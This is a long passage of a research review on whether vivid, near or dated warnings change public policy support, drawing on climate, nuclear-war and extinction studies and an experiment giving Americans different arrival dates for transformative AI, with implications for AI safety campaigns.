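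The task meant to reduce psychological distance had four steps. Participants first read that climate change was already affecting every region and causing widespread harm. They then read about two recent disasters in their own part of the world, which for Americans were a record heatwave in 2021 and Hurricanes Harvey and Irma in 2017. Next, they ticked the parts of their lives that climate change affects, from a list that included food production, mental health and the economy, and learned that the correct answer was all of them. Finally, they wrote a few sentences about how these consequences would affect them, their friends and family, and their community, imagining that it was happening today.

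This is a much stronger treatment than replacing "the world" with "the UK", and it includes the kind of personal connection that worked for Langlais and colleagues. It also changes time, place and social connection together while supplying facts and vivid examples. The comparison group read Dickens rather than a text about distant climate impacts, so the trial can't separate the effect of nearness from the effect of the information. The researchers also didn't ask participants how near climate change felt, so *a* (the task's effect on closeness) is unknown.

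The researchers measured four outcomes. Belief was average agreement, from 0 to 100, with four statements such as "Climate change poses a serious threat to humanity". Policy support was average agreement with nine measures, including carbon taxes and forest protection. Participants also said whether they would share a post about eating less meat and dairy. Finally, they did a tedious task, searching pages of numbers for certain digits, and each page they completed, up to eight, paid for a real tree.

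| Outcome | Distance task | Letter to a future generation | Best result of the 11 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Belief (0–100) | Up 2.3 points | Up, by less than the distance task | Distance task |
| Policy support (0–100) | Up, by less than the letter | Up 2.6 points | Letter |
| Willingness to share | Up | Up | Frightening "doom and gloom" text, up 12.1 percentage points |
| Trees planted (0–8) | Down | Down | None beat the control group |

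The first two effects, which the paper gives as percentages, are points on the scale, not shares of people who changed their minds. The researchers estimated that belief averaged 85.7 without any message, so the distance task raised it to about 88. The letter raised policy support from about 72 to 75. These gains are roughly 0.09 standard deviations for belief and 0.13 for policy support. The second would correspond to a shift of about five percentage points in an evenly split poll, which is a lot for a few minutes' writing, though the researchers measured opinion immediately afterwards.

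Four of the tasks, including the distance task and the letter, appeared to reduce tree planting. These tasks took the longest, so participants may have run out of patience, but some negative effects remained after the researchers adjusted for time. The researchers also suggest that vivid consequences can make planting a few trees look futile. The Texas researchers gave a similar explanation for why their text about a local wildfire made people less willing to share a post on diet.

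The distance task strengthened belief even among climate sceptics, whose initial belief the researchers estimated at below 35 out of 100. It did little for sceptics' support for policy, and raised support mainly among people whose initial belief was between about 35 and 90. The letter raised policy support at nearly every level of initial belief, while the frightening text reduced it among people who started below 65. These patterns are less certain than the overall effects because the researchers had to estimate everyone's initial belief from answers given after the message.

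Berkebile-Weinberg, Goldwert and colleagues (2024), in *The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide*, split 51,224 of these participants into liberals and conservatives within each country. The distance task strengthened belief in both groups but significantly raised policy support only among liberals, while the letter raised it in both. This is weak evidence that nearness persuades liberals more, because when the researchers directly tested whether each message affected the two groups' policy support differently, they found a significant difference only for the frightening text, which lowered conservatives' support.

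### Belief moves more easily than policy support

The American experiments that preceded these tournaments show a similar split between belief and policy. *Influencing climate change attitudes in the United States* (Rode, Dent and colleagues, 2021) pooled 396 effects from 76 experiments that compared a message with a control group, with 76,033 participants in total. Some messages aimed to spread doubt, so the paper separately analysed the 312 effects of messages meant to strengthen concern or support. These averaged 0.08 SD, which means that a randomly chosen person who had seen such a message would have a more climate-friendly attitude than a randomly chosen person who hadn't about 52% of the time.

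Support for climate policy rose by only 0.01 SD, compared with 0.12 SD for belief that climate change is happening and 0.10 SD for belief that humans cause it. Rode and colleagues suggest this is because policies imply costs, people have to see how a policy would solve the problem before they back it, and many of the messages were aimed at belief. Messages that made climate change feel near had an average effect of 0.13 SD across all attitudes, but only six samples tested them, too few for the estimate to be reliable. Messages designed to sow doubt had a much larger effect, −0.29 SD, so an opponent could easily undo a campaign's gains.

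In the 63-country trial, the same people answered questions about belief and policy support, and the two had a correlation of 0.68 in the control group. If belief caused all of that correlation, which is a generous assumption, the distance task's 0.09 SD gain in belief would raise policy support by about 0.06 SD, or a little over one point on the scale. The letter raised policy support by 2.6 points even though it strengthened belief less than the distance task did, so more than half of the letter's effect probably came from something other than stronger belief.

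A campaigner who judged messages by whether they convinced people of the danger would have picked the distance task over the letter, which won more support. The difference makes sense because the distance task mostly gives evidence that climate change is real and harmful, without mentioning any remedy, while the letter has people describe what they are doing about climate change.

Other messages also raised policy support without presenting the harm as near. One described successful campaigns, including local protests against fossil fuels and the international effort to restore the ozone layer, and raised support among both liberals and conservatives.

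### Does the letter work by making the future feel near?

Participants think of a child now under five and imagine that child as an adult with a family in about 2055, finding a letter written today. In the letter, participants tell the family what they have done, and still want to do, to leave a habitable planet, and how they would like future generations to remember them.

The letter looks further into the future than anything in the distance task. It involves no local disaster, and the writer isn't the one in danger. If a near date and personal risk were what mattered, the letter should have done worse.

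However, the letter is written to a child the writer cares about, so *Enhancing climate resilience with proximal cues in personalized climate disaster preparedness messaging* treats it as another way to reduce psychological distance, in this case social distance. The paper counts both of the trial's winners as evidence for bringing climate change closer. Shrum's earlier finding that writing such a letter made 2050 feel closer fits this reading. But if a hurricane in your state today and a child's life in 2055 both count as "near", almost any successful message will count too. Testing the claim requires directly measuring how close climate change feels to people after they write the letter.

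Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, assigned 7,624 American adults to one of 17 tasks or a control group. In four of the tasks, people imagined and wrote about a future scene involving either themselves or a fictional character. The future was either a bad one that action could have prevented or a good one that action had brought about.

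Imagining oneself in the bad future raised intentions to act more than any other task. These included personal changes, such as driving less, and collective actions, such as volunteering or contacting representatives. Writing a letter to a child who would read it in 2050 had the second-largest effect. Imagining a fictional character in the bad future had a smaller effect, and imagining the good futures had no significant effect. Planning a specific action and listing its personal benefits over the next six months also raised intentions.

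Neither the task of imagining your own life in a climate disaster nor the letter made climate change feel closer in time, place or social terms. The disaster task's apparent success may therefore not be due to proximising, even though the task was very personal. It increased fear, anger and the sense of risk, while the letter increased anger, hope, determination and people's confidence that they could act.

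Each of these groups had about 390 people and the control group had 850, so the trial could have missed a shift in distance smaller than about 0.17 SD. If *b* were 0.3, a shift of that size would add only 0.05 SD to the outcome. A floor effect is also possible, because the researchers recruited only people who believed in climate change and the sample leaned liberal, so many participants may already have felt close to the problem.

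Writing the letter did make people rate news headlines about climate change as more relevant to themselves and to people they knew, which resembles feeling closer to the problem. Writing comments on why such headlines mattered to them or to people they knew had the same effect, and also made people more willing to share climate news. Relevance and distance may therefore be different feelings, even though people call both "closeness". Someone can come to feel that climate change concerns their family without believing that it will arrive any sooner.

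Sinclair and colleagues' main outcomes did not include policy support, so their results can't show whether greater relevance leads people to back laws. The results do cast doubt on the popular idea that people act because they believe their actions make a difference. Information about the impact of personal choices, including carbon footprints, convinced people that those choices matter but did not make them intend to do more. Imagining themselves in a bad future strengthened people's intentions without convincing them that their choices matter. Witte's model gives response efficacy (belief that the remedy works) a larger role than these results suggest, but his prediction is about frightening messages, and the carbon footprint tasks weren't meant to frighten anyone.

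### From approval to political action

Goldwert and colleagues used the letter as the benchmark in a later American tournament that measured advocacy among 31,324 participants. They chose it because it had been the best message for increasing policy support in the United States in the 63-country trial. The letter increased commitments to personal changes, such as flying less, and financial advocacy, such as donating. It did not significantly increase political advocacy, which combined signing a petition, writing to a representative and supporting climate-friendly politicians.

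The most successful message for political advocacy described campaigns that had worked and the happiness and friendships people can gain by joining one. It raised political advocacy by 6 percentage points and public advocacy, such as attending marches, by 10. Two weeks later, the researchers found no difference between any message and the control group, but only about a quarter of participants had returned. With roughly 450 people per group, they would probably have detected the largest original effect, 0.30 SD, if it had lasted in full, but they could easily have missed it if it had halved.

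Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) likewise stress the limits of short messages in *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*. The successful messages in their trial moved American attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, and none increased donations.

### Adapting the two tasks to AI

The letter is easier to adapt to AI than the distance task, which needs recent local disasters that AI lacks. A person could write to a child about trying to keep AI under human control. But while most people have done something for the environment, if only recycling, few have done anything about AI. Most would therefore have little to put in the letter, and writing it might leave them feeling guilty or helpless instead of determined.

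Among climate sceptics, the distance task strengthened belief but did little to increase policy support. If many people still doubt that an AI catastrophe is realistic, a warning that makes it feel near might have to convince them that it could happen before it wins their support for a safety law.

The letter also depends on someone being alive to read it in 2055, so it works poorly for extinction. It works better for a future in which people live under AI systems they can no longer control, because a grandchild could ask what the writer did to prevent it.

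## Experiments and films about nuclear war and human extinction

Nobody has lived through a war between nuclear superpowers or human extinction, so research on them is a closer comparison for AI catastrophe than climate research is. However, much of this nuclear and extinction research is old, and it often addresses a different question, such as how bad extinction would be or whether a government should use its own nuclear weapons.

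### What people think makes extinction bad

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everybody. Most ranked them in that order. The researchers then asked whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dying or between 80% and 100% dying.

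Counting only deaths, the first difference is four times the second, so people who choose the second must be counting something else, most obviously the loss of every later generation. Only 23% of British participants and 19% of Americans chose the second, a choice the researchers describe as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

Other participants saw one of four altered versions. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe sterilized people instead of killing them. A third added a reminder to consider the long term, pointing out that humanity could recover if some people survived but would have no future if everyone died. The fourth described humanity's future, if people survived, as very long and better than today in every way, with no war, crime or depression.

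| Version | British participants who found extinction uniquely bad | American participants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% |
| Description of a wonderful future | 77% | 67% |

The study had 1,251 British and 855 American participants. Every difference from the original version is significant except the American result for sterilisation. The percentages leave out people who ranked the three outcomes in an unexpected order, and these people made up as much as 22% of a group. When everyone is counted, the British figures are 19% for the original, 39% for the reminder and 67% for the wonderful future, so the pattern holds.

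Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate death and suffering, which are nearly as great when 80% of people die as when everyone does. A vivid scene of an AI wiping out humanity mostly shows people dying, so it might make AI more frightening without making extinction seem much worse than a disaster with survivors. The study didn't test vivid scenes, but a few sentences reminding participants what would be lost had a large effect. That reminder came close to telling participants which consideration ought to count, so some may have given the answer they thought was expected.

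Whether voters find extinction uniquely bad matters for a measure aimed specifically at extinction, but it may not matter for a law meant to prevent AI disasters of every size. Suppose one voter scores the death of 80% of humanity at −80 and extinction at −100, while another scores extinction at −1,000. A rule that cuts the chance of extinction by one percentage point is worth 1 to the first voter and 10 to the second, so the second should accept much greater sacrifices for it.

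Campaigners are unlikely to notice this gap from their own reactions. Among 28 people who had made reducing such risks their main cause, 86% found extinction uniquely bad without being prompted.

### Bad and fairly likely, but not a priority

*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) examined whether people's judgements about extinction affect what they want governments to do. When asked only about extinction, 63% of 185 Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. When another 251 Americans ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transport and car crashes. A poll that asks only about an AI safety law can overstate support in the same way.

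The median estimate of the chance of human extinction this century was 5% among American participants and 15% among 143 Chinese participants. More than nine in ten of the Americans thought humanity could do something to reduce the risk. But participants said extinction would have to be much more likely before it deserved top priority, with median answers of 30% in the United States and 40% in China.

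The researchers then tried to lower that threshold. Half of 1,000 Americans first said how likely the death of everyone in a city of one million would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. This made the scale of extinction more obvious, and the median threshold for extinction fell from 20% to 9.5%. Yet when participants chose between spending on preventing extinction and spending on five everyday issues, the two halves answered almost identically (a difference of 0.07 SD, with a confidence interval from roughly −0.05 to 0.19).

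People may have lowered their threshold only to stay consistent with the answer they had just given about the city. In another experiment, 10 to 15 minutes of training in multiplying the likelihood of a disaster by its size didn't change people's priorities either. A campaign that persuades people that AI catastrophe is more likely or larger may therefore not change how they rank it among their other concerns.

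### *The Day After*

On 20 November 1983 the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear attack on the United States, set around Kansas City and the nearby town of Lawrence. About 100 million people watched. The film was proximising, in the sense used in the climate experiments, because it set the war in the viewers' own country and time, among people like them.

Both sides of the arms debate expected the 1983 television film *The Day After* to change minds, as Overpeck (2012) recounts in *Remember! it's Only a Movie!* Groups that wanted a nuclear freeze (a halt to the build-up of weapons) organised viewing parties and vigils. Conservatives predicted public hysteria, and some psychiatrists advised people not to watch alone.

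In *Before and After "The Day After"*, Adams and colleagues (1984) telephoned a national sample on the evening the film aired, 510 people before the broadcast and 418 after it. Support for a mutual nuclear freeze, opposition to unilateral disarmament, and beliefs about how likely or severe a nuclear war would be did not change.

With groups of that size, the survey could reliably detect only shifts of about nine points or more on an evenly split question, so it may have missed a smaller one. Support for the freeze also had little room to grow, since polls by 1982 had put it as high as eight in ten. The people surveyed by phone an hour or two after the film had not yet talked it over with anyone.

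One answer did change, in a way the freeze campaign would not have wanted. The share of people who declined to say whether President Ronald Reagan or Walter Mondale, a Democratic presidential candidate, was more likely to preside over a nuclear war rose from 47% before the film to 58% afterwards, so fewer people were linking Reagan with the danger. The journal version, *Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986), calls this a "rally-round-the-flag" effect. The researchers also checked messages to the White House, Congress and anti-nuclear groups and found no new movement forming.

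Straight after the broadcast, Secretary of State George Shultz told ABC that the film showed why the United States kept a deterrent. The film had made nuclear war look terrible without settling how to prevent it, so viewers could take it as an argument for or against the administration's policy. A vivid depiction of an AI catastrophe would also leave open how to prevent one, and a company could argue that the safest course is for responsible developers to build the technology first.

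Nelson and Slem (1984), in *Attitudes about Arms Control and Effects of "The Day After"*, surveyed 370 students eight days before the film and ten days after it. Those who watched it became more anxious about nuclear war and more convinced of its harmful effects, but their attitudes to arms control didn't change. Nelson and Slem's explanation is that those attitudes also depended on beliefs the film didn't address, such as what the Soviet Union wanted and whether the United States needed to be ahead. Opinion on an AI pause could likewise depend more on beliefs about foreign rivals than on fear.

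The evidence on salience is mixed. For *Dramatic Television and Agenda Setting*, Miller and Quarles (1984) interviewed 92 adults in Knoxville, Tennessee, before the film was broadcast and 232 afterwards. Watching it made people more likely to name nuclear issues as a main concern, but didn't change how important they thought nuclear war was compared with inflation, unemployment, crime and military involvement abroad. Similarly, Coleman and colleagues' participants didn't change where they ranked extinction among other issues. With only 92 people in the first wave, Miller and Quarles could have missed a moderate change.

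Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, argued that polls on government policy had missed most of the film's effect. They surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards, and found substantial changes in the salience of nuclear war and in how people felt about it. People felt more passive about the prospect of war, rated their chances of survival lower, had less desire to survive, and were less confident that their own actions could help prevent war. Even so, they were more likely to say they would take part in anti-nuclear activities, especially if they had watched the film.

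Witte's model suggests the opposite result, but Sinclair and colleagues' climate trial had a similarly unexpected one. Both studies measured what people said they would do. The 1983 checks on letters and phone calls found no matching surge in activity.

Schofield and Pavelchak found many of the same changes in people who hadn't seen the film, and attribute them to the publicity and controversy, which reached everybody. But other news can also affect the results of a before-and-after survey, and three days after the broadcast the Soviet delegation walked out of the missile talks in Geneva. Comparing viewers with non-viewers helps only partly, because people chose whether to watch.

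In *When Imagination Defies Television*, Steyaert and colleagues (1985) expected the film to weaken people's will to prevent nuclear war, because it frightened them without offering a remedy. They surveyed 63 students before and after they watched it, along with 316 who had not seen it. Viewers became more negative about nuclear weapons, while non-viewers became more favourable towards nuclear warfare. The researchers acknowledge that most other studies of the film did not find similar effects, and a sample of 63 viewers is too small to outweigh those studies.

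Some viewers interpreted the film to fit their existing views. Overpeck describes two families who appeared on a television news programme. The Levys, who supported deterrence, called the film propaganda, and the Bartons, who supported the freeze, called it a slap in the face for the complacent. Terror management theory predicts that people will harden their views like this, but both families had already demonstrated for their causes and would probably have reacted the same way to any film on the subject.

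### Did the film change policy?

*Facing nuclear reality, 35 years after "The Day After"* (2018), by the campaign group Physicians for Social Responsibility, credits the film with a major role in shaping American opinion about nuclear weapons. The surveys taken at the time support an effect on anxiety but not on policy views.

Opinion surveys can't test the separate claim that *The Day After* changed policy through its effect on President Reagan. Reagan watched the film at Camp David a month before the broadcast and wrote in his diary that it was "very effective & left me greatly depressed". Craig (2023), in an article also titled *The Day After*, argues that the events of that autumn, including the screening, led to a stark reversal in Reagan's rhetoric and policy.

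Overpeck finds no immediate effect on foreign policy. By this account, the film convinced Reagan that nobody could win a nuclear war, but he responded by speeding up research on missile defence and still insisted on placing new missiles in Europe. Reagan could be deeply affected by the film and still conclude that the existing policy was right. The film may have had a slower influence on the arms talks of the later 1980s, but it came out in the same season as the Soviet shooting down of a Korean airliner and a NATO exercise that the Soviet military nearly mistook for an attack. Historians can't isolate the film's effect because they have only one president to study and no comparison case.

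### Describing what the weapons do

Survey experiments can separate the effect of a message from the effect of news events. Koch and Wells ran one with the polling firm YouGov in 2018, reported in *Do Americans Support Using Nuclear Weapons Because They Don't Understand the Consequences?* Respondents read that a foreign country was trying to develop nuclear weapons, and chose between a nuclear and a conventional strike to stop it. Some also read what each kind of strike would do to buildings and surroundings, and others read what it would do to civilians.

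Without any description, 22% preferred the nuclear strike, compared with 14% after reading about the civilians. The researchers also asked whether people would approve if the president chose the nuclear strike, whatever their own preference. Approval was 67% without the description and 35% with it. That 32-point fall is roughly 0.64 SD, larger than any change in policy support in the climate experiments.

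The people in the story were foreigners in an enemy country, and the added detail did not bring them any closer to the reader. The detail was also new to many respondents, some of whom thought nuclear weapons kill quickly and painlessly. One had chosen the nuclear strike to spare people the lingering effects of a cruise missile.

Peace Science Digest's *Awareness of the Specific Harm Caused by Nuclear Weapons Reduces Americans' Support* (2022), a summary of a paper, reports that a description of this harm increased sympathy for the victims but also made respondents think about harm to themselves and their own country. In a second experiment, an explicit risk of nuclear retaliation also reduced support. Personal danger may therefore have had some effect apart from sympathy.

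Ingram (2023), in *Public awareness of nuclear winter and implications for escalation control*, tested whether learning about nuclear winter changes support for using nuclear weapons. Nuclear winter is the theory that smoke from burning cities would block sunlight for years and cause worldwide famine. Ingram recruited 1,500 people in Britain and 1,500 in the United States and showed half of them two infographics about it for one minute. One gave estimates from a 2022 study in which an all-out nuclear war starves five billion people. All participants then read fictional news reports in which Russia explodes three nuclear weapons over Ukraine, and said whether they would support a nuclear strike on Russia.

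Ingram's headline is that support was 16% lower among informed Americans and 13% lower among informed Britons. Those are proportions of the people who supported a strike. In percentage points, the falls are about 3.6 and 2.9. Ingram also gives counts for voters of the two governing parties, and subtracting them from the totals shows what happened among everyone else:

| Supported a nuclear strike on Russia | Without infographics | With infographics |
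| --- | --- | --- |
| All Americans | 158 of 750 (21%) | 131 of 750 (17%) |
| Democrats | 96 (25%) | 66 (16%) |
| Other Americans | 62 (17%) | 65 (20%) |
| All Britons | 157 of 750 (21%) | 135 of 750 (18%) |
| Conservatives | 38 (33%) | 27 (22%) |
| Other Britons | 119 (19%) | 108 (17%) |

Ingram describes all the reported results as statistically significant, but a standard test on these counts shows no significant difference in either country alone. With the two countries pooled, support fell by 3.3 points, with a confidence interval from about 0.4 to 6.1, so there was probably a small effect. In the United States, the fall came entirely from Democrats. Support among other Americans rose slightly, but chance could easily explain that.

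The infographics may not explain the whole effect, because the informed group first answered questions about how many people would die from blast, radiation and starvation, and the others did not. On the other hand, everyone read a warning that the more aggressive options risked a wider nuclear war. This gave even the uninformed group a reason for caution, which may have shrunk the difference.

Neither experiment included counter-arguments. In *Atomic Arguments and Counter-Arguments*, Sagan and Valentino (2025) tested messages about the legality of nuclear weapons, their military effectiveness and the precedent that using them would set. Most had modest effects, which counter-arguments could reverse. The warning that American use might make adversaries more likely to use nuclear weapons in future reduced support the most. CISAC, the Stanford research centre where Sagan works, infers in *Ten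 Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion* that strategic concerns about the future may persuade people better than abstract moral claims. Sagan and Valentino expect a message to work best when it tells people something new, addresses what they already care about and holds up against counter-arguments, none of which a frightening scenario is certain to do.

Projections of more deaths can also weaken support for caution. In experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans, *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) found that opponents of nuclear weapons became more willing to accept their use as projected American troop deaths rose. People appalled by a strike that would kill thousands of civilians might still support it to prevent an attack that would kill millions. Similarly, a warning that a hostile country's AI could kill millions might increase support for building a more powerful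 one at home rather than for precautionary policy.

### Does the memory of Hiroshima spoil the comparison?

These findings may not apply to AI, because nuclear weapons have already destroyed two cities. People who watched *The Day After* had seen photographs of Hiroshima, and many were old enough to remember the Second World War. They knew what a bomb was, who might drop it and roughly what would follow. No AI takeover has happened, so people have no photographs or survivors' accounts to bring to mind when they judge how likely one is (the availability heuristic), and they disagree about whether it is possible at all.

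*Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986) reviewed more than 50 studies going back to 1945. When Americans described a nuclear war, they used about twice as much abstract content as concrete, and talked more about ruined buildings than about hurt people. Hiroshima's survivors, by contrast, talked almost entirely about human misery. Most Americans did not expect to survive a nuclear war, yet they seldom worried about one. About 77% supported a mutual nuclear freeze, but hardly any wrote a letter, signed a petition or joined an organisation to support it.

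The memory of Hiroshima did not give Americans a strong aversion to using the bomb either. *Atomic Aversion*, a survey experiment by Press, Sagan and Valentino, found that their aversion was weak and that they judged nuclear use mainly by its military usefulness. The 67% who would have approved of a president's nuclear strike in Koch and Wells's experiment presumably knew about Hiroshima.

The objection applies more strongly to Koch and Wells's study than to some of the other evidence. They could describe burns and radiation sickness as facts, because doctors have treated both. No equivalent facts exist about AI catastrophe, so the 32-point fall they found is a poor guide to the effect an AI scenario could have.

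Ingram's experiment is a better guide because nobody has experienced a nuclear winter and scientists dispute how severe it would be, as Ingram told participants. Only 9% of American and 5% of British respondents said they knew a lot about nuclear winter from the debates of the 1980s. A one-minute warning about it lowered support for a nuclear strike by about three points, with a real war in the news and no opponent telling respondents that the disaster was science fiction.

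## Telling people that powerful AI will arrive sooner or later

The nuclear experiments varied what people knew about a disaster, but not when it would come. With AI, the date is the easiest thing to change, because a writer can replace 2060 with 2030 without changing the size of the harm. Anil Menon, a political scientist at the University of California, Merced, and Baobao Zhang of Syracuse University did this in a survey experiment, *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (*The Journal of Politics*, 2025).

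### One forecast with three dates

In March 2024, Menon and Zhang randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI", and that progress in machine learning and robotics could put people out of work in many occupations, including nursing, teaching, legal work and software engineering. What these three groups read was meant to differ only in the year the AI would arrive, which was 2026, 2030 or 2060. The fourth group, the control, received no timeline.

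Everyone then estimated when automation would reach their own job and other people's jobs, said how confident they were, and rated their worry about job loss. They also gave their views on policies including limits on automation, universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work), public money for job retraining, and more funding for AI research. Only the limits on automation resemble precautionary policy. Basic income and retraining help people after machines have taken their jobs, and more research funding might make those job losses happen sooner.

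Of the 2026, 2030 and 2060 forecasts, only the 2060 one made people significantly more worried about losing jobs than the control group, according to UC Merced's press release, *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). This finding is about worry, not support for any policy. The release is easy to misread because it opens by reporting that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, while Menon and Zhang state in the journal abstract that shorter timelines generally did not increase concern.

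Pooling the three groups that had read dated forecasts, the researchers found a modest rise in concern about technological unemployment but no change in policy preferences. These groups also expected automation somewhat sooner, though the researchers did not consider the shift meaningful.

The result for 2060 is odd. Someone aged 30 in 2024 will be 66 in 2060, so powerful AI arriving then would threaten few of the careers of people who were working in 2024. The researchers suggest that 2060 seemed more credible than a claim of imminent disruption, but chance is at least as good an explanation. Three dates and eight outcomes make 24 comparisons with the control group, and about one would look significant even if the texts had no effect. A significant result for 2060 and a non-significant one for 2026 also don't establish that the two texts had different effects.

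### What the experiment could have missed

If the four groups were equal in size, each had 610 people. By the rule of thumb given earlier, the smallest difference the experiment could reliably detect between two groups was 2.8 × √(2/610), or about 0.16 SD. On a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly, that is about eight percentage points. A true gain of five points would have been statistically significant about two times in five.

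The null result is therefore good evidence against a large effect. If the measured difference in support between two groups was close to zero, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 0.11 SD on either side, which excludes a gain of more than about six points. A gain of three or four points would still be useful to a campaign, and the experiment provides little evidence about whether giving people an early date could produce one.

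Pooling the three groups given dated forecasts lets the comparison with the control group detect smaller differences, down to about 0.13 SD. But any difference may come partly from hearing the forecast at all, whatever its date.

In the pooled result, worry rose but policy support didn't. This doesn't show that worry has no influence on policy views, because one would expect the same result if worry had a small effect. For example, if the forecasts raised worry by 0.15 SD, and each SD of worry raised policy support by 0.2 SD, support would rise by 0.03 SD. A researcher would need about 17,400 people per group to detect that reliably.

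### Why the date made so little difference

Menon and Zhang's explanation is that Americans' beliefs about automation are hard to change. Zhang had found something similar in three earlier experiments, summarised in the Berkman Klein Center's *No rage against machines* (2019). Raising awareness of workplace automation did not increase support for policies that would prepare workers for it. It also did not reduce opposition to globalisation, which might have fallen if people had begun to blame machines instead of foreign trade.

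Other research suggests these beliefs are less fixed. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024), in *The End of Work Feels Near*, surveyed Americans and Germans and gave some of them scientific information about the likely effects of automation on jobs. The information reduced their concerns, so people do update their beliefs, at least when the news is reassuring. How they responded depended on what they already believed about the future of work. Opposite reactions among different readers could also have cancelled out in Menon and Zhang's averages, and an experiment of that size could reliably detect a difference between two equal-sized groups only if it was at least about 0.32 standard deviations.

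Golin and Rauh report in *The Impact of Fear of Automation* that workers' perceived probability of losing their own job to automation has a causal effect on their policy preferences. If so, the link between threat and policy (*b* in the earlier equation) is not zero even on this subject. But Golin and Rauh studied workers' own risk, while Menon and Zhang gave people a date for the arrival of a technology that would affect many professions. A nurse could accept that transformative AI will arrive in 2026 and still think hospitals will go on hiring nurses.

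Many people do seem to reason in this way. Arntz and colleagues found that a majority saw digital technologies and automation as a major threat to employment overall, while only a quarter were concerned about their own prospects. An earlier date makes the danger closer in time. But if people are calm because they believe it will happen to somebody else, the distance that matters is social, and an earlier date doesn't change it. The French climate experiment by Langlais and colleagues is consistent with this, since immediate consequences felt closer only to students who had linked them to their own lives.

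People may also have responded to automation in ways the questionnaire didn't cover. *AI labor politics*, a review of this research, cites studies in which the spread of industrial robots increased support for the far right and for economic nationalism, although workers did not turn against the machines themselves. A voter whose job is threatened might want tariffs or a new government rather than limits on automation.

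Disbelief in the forecasts is harder to assess because, as Menon and Zhang acknowledge, they didn't test how credible people found them. The 2026 text stated that machines could replace teachers and software engineers in less than three years. People who thought this absurd would have kept their own estimate of the date, and estimates barely moved. But a nurse who believed the forecast and didn't apply it to nursing would also have kept the same estimate, so the answers fit both explanations. Asking people separately when they expected transformative AI to arrive and when they expected it to take their jobs would distinguish the two.

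Another possible explanation is that people already expected powerful AI by the early dates. In Sentience Institute's *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, from 2023, Americans' median forecast was two years until artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do whatever people can do. Someone who already expected AGI by 2025 would find nothing alarming in the 2026 text. This explains the null results for 2026 and 2030 fairly well, but it also implies that the 2060 text should have reduced worry, since it put the danger off by 35 years. Worry rose instead, so either that rise was a fluke or short expectations of AGI had little to do with how people felt about their jobs.

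A single paragraph is also a weak way to change people's minds. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) measured how much people with at least a master's-level understanding of machine learning, or a year's work experience in it, agreed with statements about AI before and after a short reading. None of the readings changed their views significantly. Specialists probably hold firmer opinions than the public, so this is only a rough guide to how the public would respond. The paragraphs in Menon and Zhang's experiment did have some effect, since concern rose in the pooled groups. Students in Perth who saw a drought map with one of three dates gave about the same amount to charity whichever date it was.

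Of these explanations, the weak text and the missing personal connection fit the evidence best. Both imply that a stronger message might have more effect, but neither implies that an earlier date would be the reason.

### From job loss to catastrophe

This experiment's biggest limitation is that the danger it described was unemployment. Respondents did not read about loss of human control or mass death, and they did not answer questions about safety tests or a pause in AI development.

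A date may matter more for a catastrophe than for job loss. Someone who expects to lose a job in 2060 has decades to retrain, save or retire, and a government can compensate people afterward, but neither is possible with extinction. Safety tests also aim to prevent harm, whereas basic income only softens it, so someone who came to feel that the danger was near would have a more direct reason to support the tests. And people have argued about basic income along party lines for years, while fewer have a settled opinion on how to license an AI model.

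On the other hand, job loss should be easier to make feel near than catastrophe, because layoffs are familiar and most people know someone who has lost a job. Before people consider when a catastrophe might happen, they doubt whether it will happen at all. American participants in the study by Coleman and colleagues put the chance of human extinction this century at 5%. Someone with that view would see a change in the date from 2060 to 2030 as bringing forward something that almost certainly won't happen.

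An early date can also make the remedy look useless. Legislators often take years to write a law and set up an inspectorate, so voters who hear that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) is two years away may conclude that mandatory testing would come too late. In Witte's model, a threat without a believable remedy leads people to avoid the subject. A date ten years away is less frightening but leaves time for the law to work. A pause would be less affected, since a government could in principle order one quickly. The effect of a date might therefore differ between policies, and a study that averaged the results across policies would hide this difference.

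No later experiment appears to have varied the date of an AI catastrophe or of superintelligence. Menon and Zhang's is the closest, and it was run when fewer people had seen AI affect their own work. By 2026, the average American worker thought there was a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026, *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*). Participants in the same experiment today would start with different expectations about AI, but it is unclear whether that would make an early date more persuasive or more redundant.

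### When the date passes

A campaigner who names a year makes a prediction that people can check. Even if a forecaster is right to give AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, it is just as likely not to. A warning about a 10% chance of disaster by 2030 may be worth heeding, even though there is a 90% chance that no disaster happens by then. Honest forecasters will therefore often look wrong to people who remember only the date.

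Audiences are quite likely to remember only a forecast's date. Rode and Fischbeck (*Apocalypse now?*, 2021) reviewed forecasts of catastrophic climate change and found that those that mentioned uncertainty had a smaller online presence. Scientists mentioned uncertainty far more often than other forecasters did. Rode and Fischbeck also point out that people have only seen apocalyptic forecasts fail, since no such catastrophe has happened yet, and that scientists who try to look unanimous can make the danger seem more serious but undermine their own credibility. The study's evidence is about how widely forecasts spread, though, not how much people trust the next one.

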